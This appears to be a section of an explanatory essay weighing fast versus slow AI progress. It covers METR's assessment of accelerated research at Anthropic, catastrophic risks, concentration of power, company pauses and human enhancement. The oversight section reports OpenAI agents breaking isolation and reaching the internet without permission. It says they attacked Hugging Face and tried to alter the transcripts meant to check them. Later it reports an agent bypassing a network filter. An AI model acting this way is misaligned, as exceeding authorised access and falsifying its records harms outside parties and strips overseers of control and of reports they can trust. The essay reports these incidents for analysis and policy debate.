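The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the slow world in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect society gradually, over decades, and think people can remain in control of it. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

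Narayanan explained the reasoning in a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* A new technology passes through four stages: better methods, useful products, early adoption, and a reorganisation of work around it. The last stage is the slowest. When factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power, they kept the old layout and gained little. It took them about 40 years to learn to send power where it was needed and arrange the factory around an assembly line. Narayanan thinks this kind of reorganisation has barely begun for AI, even in software companies.

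He also argues that businesses have good reasons to be slow. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might handle the same 70% correctly every time, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time and be nearly useless without supervision. His team found that agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

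Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that self-improvement wouldn't remove these limits, because most of the obstacles lie outside AI systems and better technical designs can't overcome them. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate between Narayanan and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, uses self-driving cars as an example. Developers have to wait for the cars to encounter rare problems on real roads, and the public may not want to take part in the test.

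| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit on progress | The amount of thinking available | Testing, adoption and reorganisation |
| Effect of automating AI research | Most research speeds up | AI improves mainly at work that computers can check |
| Time over which society changes | Years | Decades |
| When people can best influence the outcome | Before companies automate their research | When people put AI to use |

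Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Their account of slow adoption fits hospitals and banks better than it fits AI companies, which use their own models as soon as they work.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of how fast an AI company is improving its models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

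METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Employees at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant. In informal polls, some said it made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

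Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks.

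The finding has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company already meets it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She adds that a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

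Other readers drew weaker conclusions. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, some sceptics objected that evidence was missing, and others observed that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute partly answers the second objection, but companies also pay for computing power to run experiments and agents.

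A doubling of speed could be the beginning of the fast world or a one-off gain from good research assistants. To tell which, someone would have to measure whether each gain in AI ability produces a further gain large enough to keep the loop going. In September, Naam calculated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 implies that about 1.8 times would be enough. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

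Narayanan and Kapoor could accept METR's result and keep their view, because they expect even fast-improving models to have slow effects. The economist Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), doubts that the debate about an explosion is the right one to have. He had earlier written that AI will probably exceed people in most respects within a couple of decades, with or without one.

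### What people could gain

An intelligence explosion could bring benefits years or decades sooner than slower progress would. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and factories that assemble materials atom by atom. MacAskill and Moorhouse add much longer healthy lives, better tools for cooperation and government, and enough wealth for everyone to live as today's billionaires do.

The World Health Organization estimated that malaria killed about 600,000 people in 2023. At that rate, if AI helped researchers end malaria deaths ten years sooner, it would save about six million lives.

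Cheap research would not guarantee this result. Malaria mostly kills children in poor countries, so companies have little commercial reason to work on it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments offer prizes, free computing power and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a treatment if someone develops it.

The slow world would have benefits too, and people would have more time to decide how to share them. Narayanan expects many workers to become something like crane operators, who direct a machine that does the heavy lifting. He points out that the number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted, about a decade ago, that AI would soon replace them. When scans become cheaper to read, doctors order more of them. But an AI that could do every part of a radiologist's job would break this pattern, so past employment is a better guide to the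 slow world than to the fast one.

Delaying these benefits would do harm, because some people would die waiting for a cure. But a catastrophe that ended human control of AI could mean losing the benefits permanently, so how much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely such a catastrophe is.

### Dangers that arrive before the defences

AI could speed up the creation of a threat more than it speeds up the response. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might help design either one, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person. If infections doubled every five days, a thousand cases would become a million in 50 days. Even a perfect vaccine designed on the first day would do little good if factories needed six months to produce enough doses.

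Chan and colleagues worry less about this imbalance in computer security, where defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses as quickly as attackers find them. But an organisation may still take weeks to approve and install a fix.

They also give reasons why the danger might develop more slowly. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else, which would give society a warning. The need for experiments and specialised materials, along with regulation, would slow down new weapons as well as new medicines. These obstacles would affect an attacker less, because someone who wants to cause an epidemic has to succeed in the laboratory only once, whereas defenders have to reach billions of people. Governments can reduce this imbalance by building vaccine factories and stockpiles in advance, even without knowing how fast AI will progress.

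### Loss of oversight

As AI takes over research, people have fewer chances to notice mistakes and may lose the skill to recognise them. Developers could use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A misaligned system (one with goals its developers didn't intend) might pass those goals on to its successors by tampering with their training.

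An incident in July 2026 showed how a developer can lose track of its own AI systems. OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 AI agents could break into computer systems. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but the agents set up a makeshift message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

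The agents also gained access to the internet without permission. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained private information. They tried to alter the transcripts that people would use to check what they had done. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

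Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, about a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

The attack is strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and that a group of agents can do things that tests of single agents would miss. It is weaker evidence about AI's long-term goals. The agents were working on hacking tasks, so hacking was an obvious method to try. They pursued a narrow aim connected with the test, and none of them trained a successor.

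The incident also weakens one argument for the slow world. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. But this harm came from an internal test and reached another company, though no customer had used the system. They also wrote in 2025 that controlling AI didn't seem particularly hard. The failures at OpenAI may have been ordinary security mistakes that engineers can fix, but a leading company made them despite having strong reasons to avoid them.

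Narayanan takes the danger more seriously in a more recent post, from September 2026. He predicts that AI will take over every task that people can specify clearly, while people continue to do the hard-to-define work between tasks. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people enough chances to check the process. He thinks this balance could break down if companies let AI develop its own successors without people.

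AI could also make oversight easier by speeding up safety research, but only if that research keeps up with the abilities it is meant to control and people have some way to check it.

### A small lead that becomes lasting power

Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could end this balance. A country might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberwarfare, and a rival that expected this might attack first. Inside a country, leaders who could replace officials and soldiers with AI would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

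The spread of technology works against such a concentration. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis finding that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed models by about four months. That gap is small at today's pace, but if the leader's research went ten times as fast, it would make as much progress in four months as it now makes in more than three years.

That gap need not last. The followers would catch up if they sped up in the same way four months later and the leader's progress then slowed as it approached some limit. The lead would become lasting power only if the leader used it to stop the others, for example by sabotaging their computers or passing laws that kept competitors out. Better defences would make this harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip factories across several democratic countries, and making sure that many people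 keep access to the best AI.

### What companies and governments have done

Most proposals start with gathering information, because outsiders can't see how much research AI does inside a company. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on the share of research AI contributes, the pace of progress, how companies supervise AI researchers, and any incidents. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure.

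Reports are more useful if someone independent can check them. Chan and colleagues suggest placing evaluators inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, along with industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, which began earlier, shows that evaluators can learn a great deal from such access, but that the public has to trust their conclusions if the company can remove the evidence.

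Limits on the pace itself would be harder to design. Chan and colleagues suggest capping how much AI abilities may increase in a given period, and preparing ways to halt particular research jobs in data centres. They warn that a government could misuse these powers to slow every company except a favoured one. The pace is also hard to measure. If a rule took effect once progress had doubled in speed, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would be too wide to show whether Anthropic had reached that point.

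So far, the companies have decided for themselves when to stop:

- After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
- Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
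- In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

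These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a delay, even when competitors might gain from it. But OpenAI's pauses in training followed incidents that its safeguards had failed to prevent, and no outside body decided when work could resume. METR found that Anthropic was developing models at twice its earlier pace in the months around the company's own pause.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. An auditor could still discover problems that a company had missed or concealed, but the company could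 ignore the findings.

People who disagree about the likelihood of an explosion agree more about the closed loop. Narayanan considers it a better target for regulation than the computing power a company uses. He quotes an OpenAI statement that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that companies should not pursue it until they can do so safely. *Iron Makes Iron* supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns against restricting the ordinary use of AI to improve AI, because that could delay progress in fields such as medicine.

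A rule that separates the two may be difficult to write. A company could keep a person in charge who approves every recommendation without understanding it. A useful rule would have to require that whoever is in charge has the time, knowledge and authority to reject a recommendation.

### Enhancing people first

Some writers would prefer that people become abler before much stronger AI is built. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and suggest using the time to make people more intelligent. Engineers usually learn which ideas are wrong by seeing them fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would get a second chance with a superintelligence, so its designers would need to recognise a bad idea before trying it. They doubt that today's researchers can do this.

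Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, compared methods of increasing human intelligence in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He thinks making advanced AI safe will probably require solving philosophical problems too hard for people alive now to solve in the time available. He favours genetic methods applied before birth because he thinks they are more likely than implants to produce large gains.

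More capable people could also build dangerous AI sooner. Bostrom considered this problem in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, beginning with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything equally. It would change when events happen but not their order or outcome. Enhancement therefore helps only if it speeds up safety work more than AI development, or improves the decisions people make at the critical moment.

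Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is 20 years away and a way to control it is 30 years away. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both lines of research, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the way to control it in 15, which is still too late. Control would arrive first only if enhancement sped up safety research more than one and a half times as much as it sped up AI research.

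Bostrom thought the effect of reaching a danger sooner depends on the kind of problem. If people can learn to handle the danger only through experience, they need time, and a faster approach leaves them less of it. If they need foresight, abler people might prepare better even in less time. Controlling a superintelligence seems to depend mostly on foresight, since people might not get a second attempt if the first fails. But researchers learned things from the Hugging Face attack that few had predicted, so experience with weaker systems is also useful.

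Greater intelligence would also do little to reduce competition between AI companies. The people who run these companies are already very capable, and several have said progress is too fast. They continue partly because each expects the others to continue. More capable people might negotiate better agreements, but they would still have to persuade their rivals to honor those agreements.

The most serious objection is that human generations are too slow. A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would start doing research in about 2052, and even an implant would probably take a decade, whereas AI might complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. If AI progresses that quickly, enhanced people would arrive long after they were needed. If it progresses slowly, they might arrive in time, but ordinary people would also have decades to learn how to control AI.

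Yudkowsky and Soares propose halting AI first. The halt would have to last about a generation, even though governments change every few years and chips and algorithms for other purposes would continue to improve. Countries able to maintain such an agreement would already have removed much of the immediate danger, and enhancement would then be a way to end the halt safely. Benson-Tilsen instead argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that nobody can be confident that AI as capable as people is close. If it is still decades away, enhancement work that starts now could still help.

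Chan and colleagues mention that the order might be reversed, with AI speeding up the development of brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. AI could shorten the time it takes to design such a device, but the trials would still take years.
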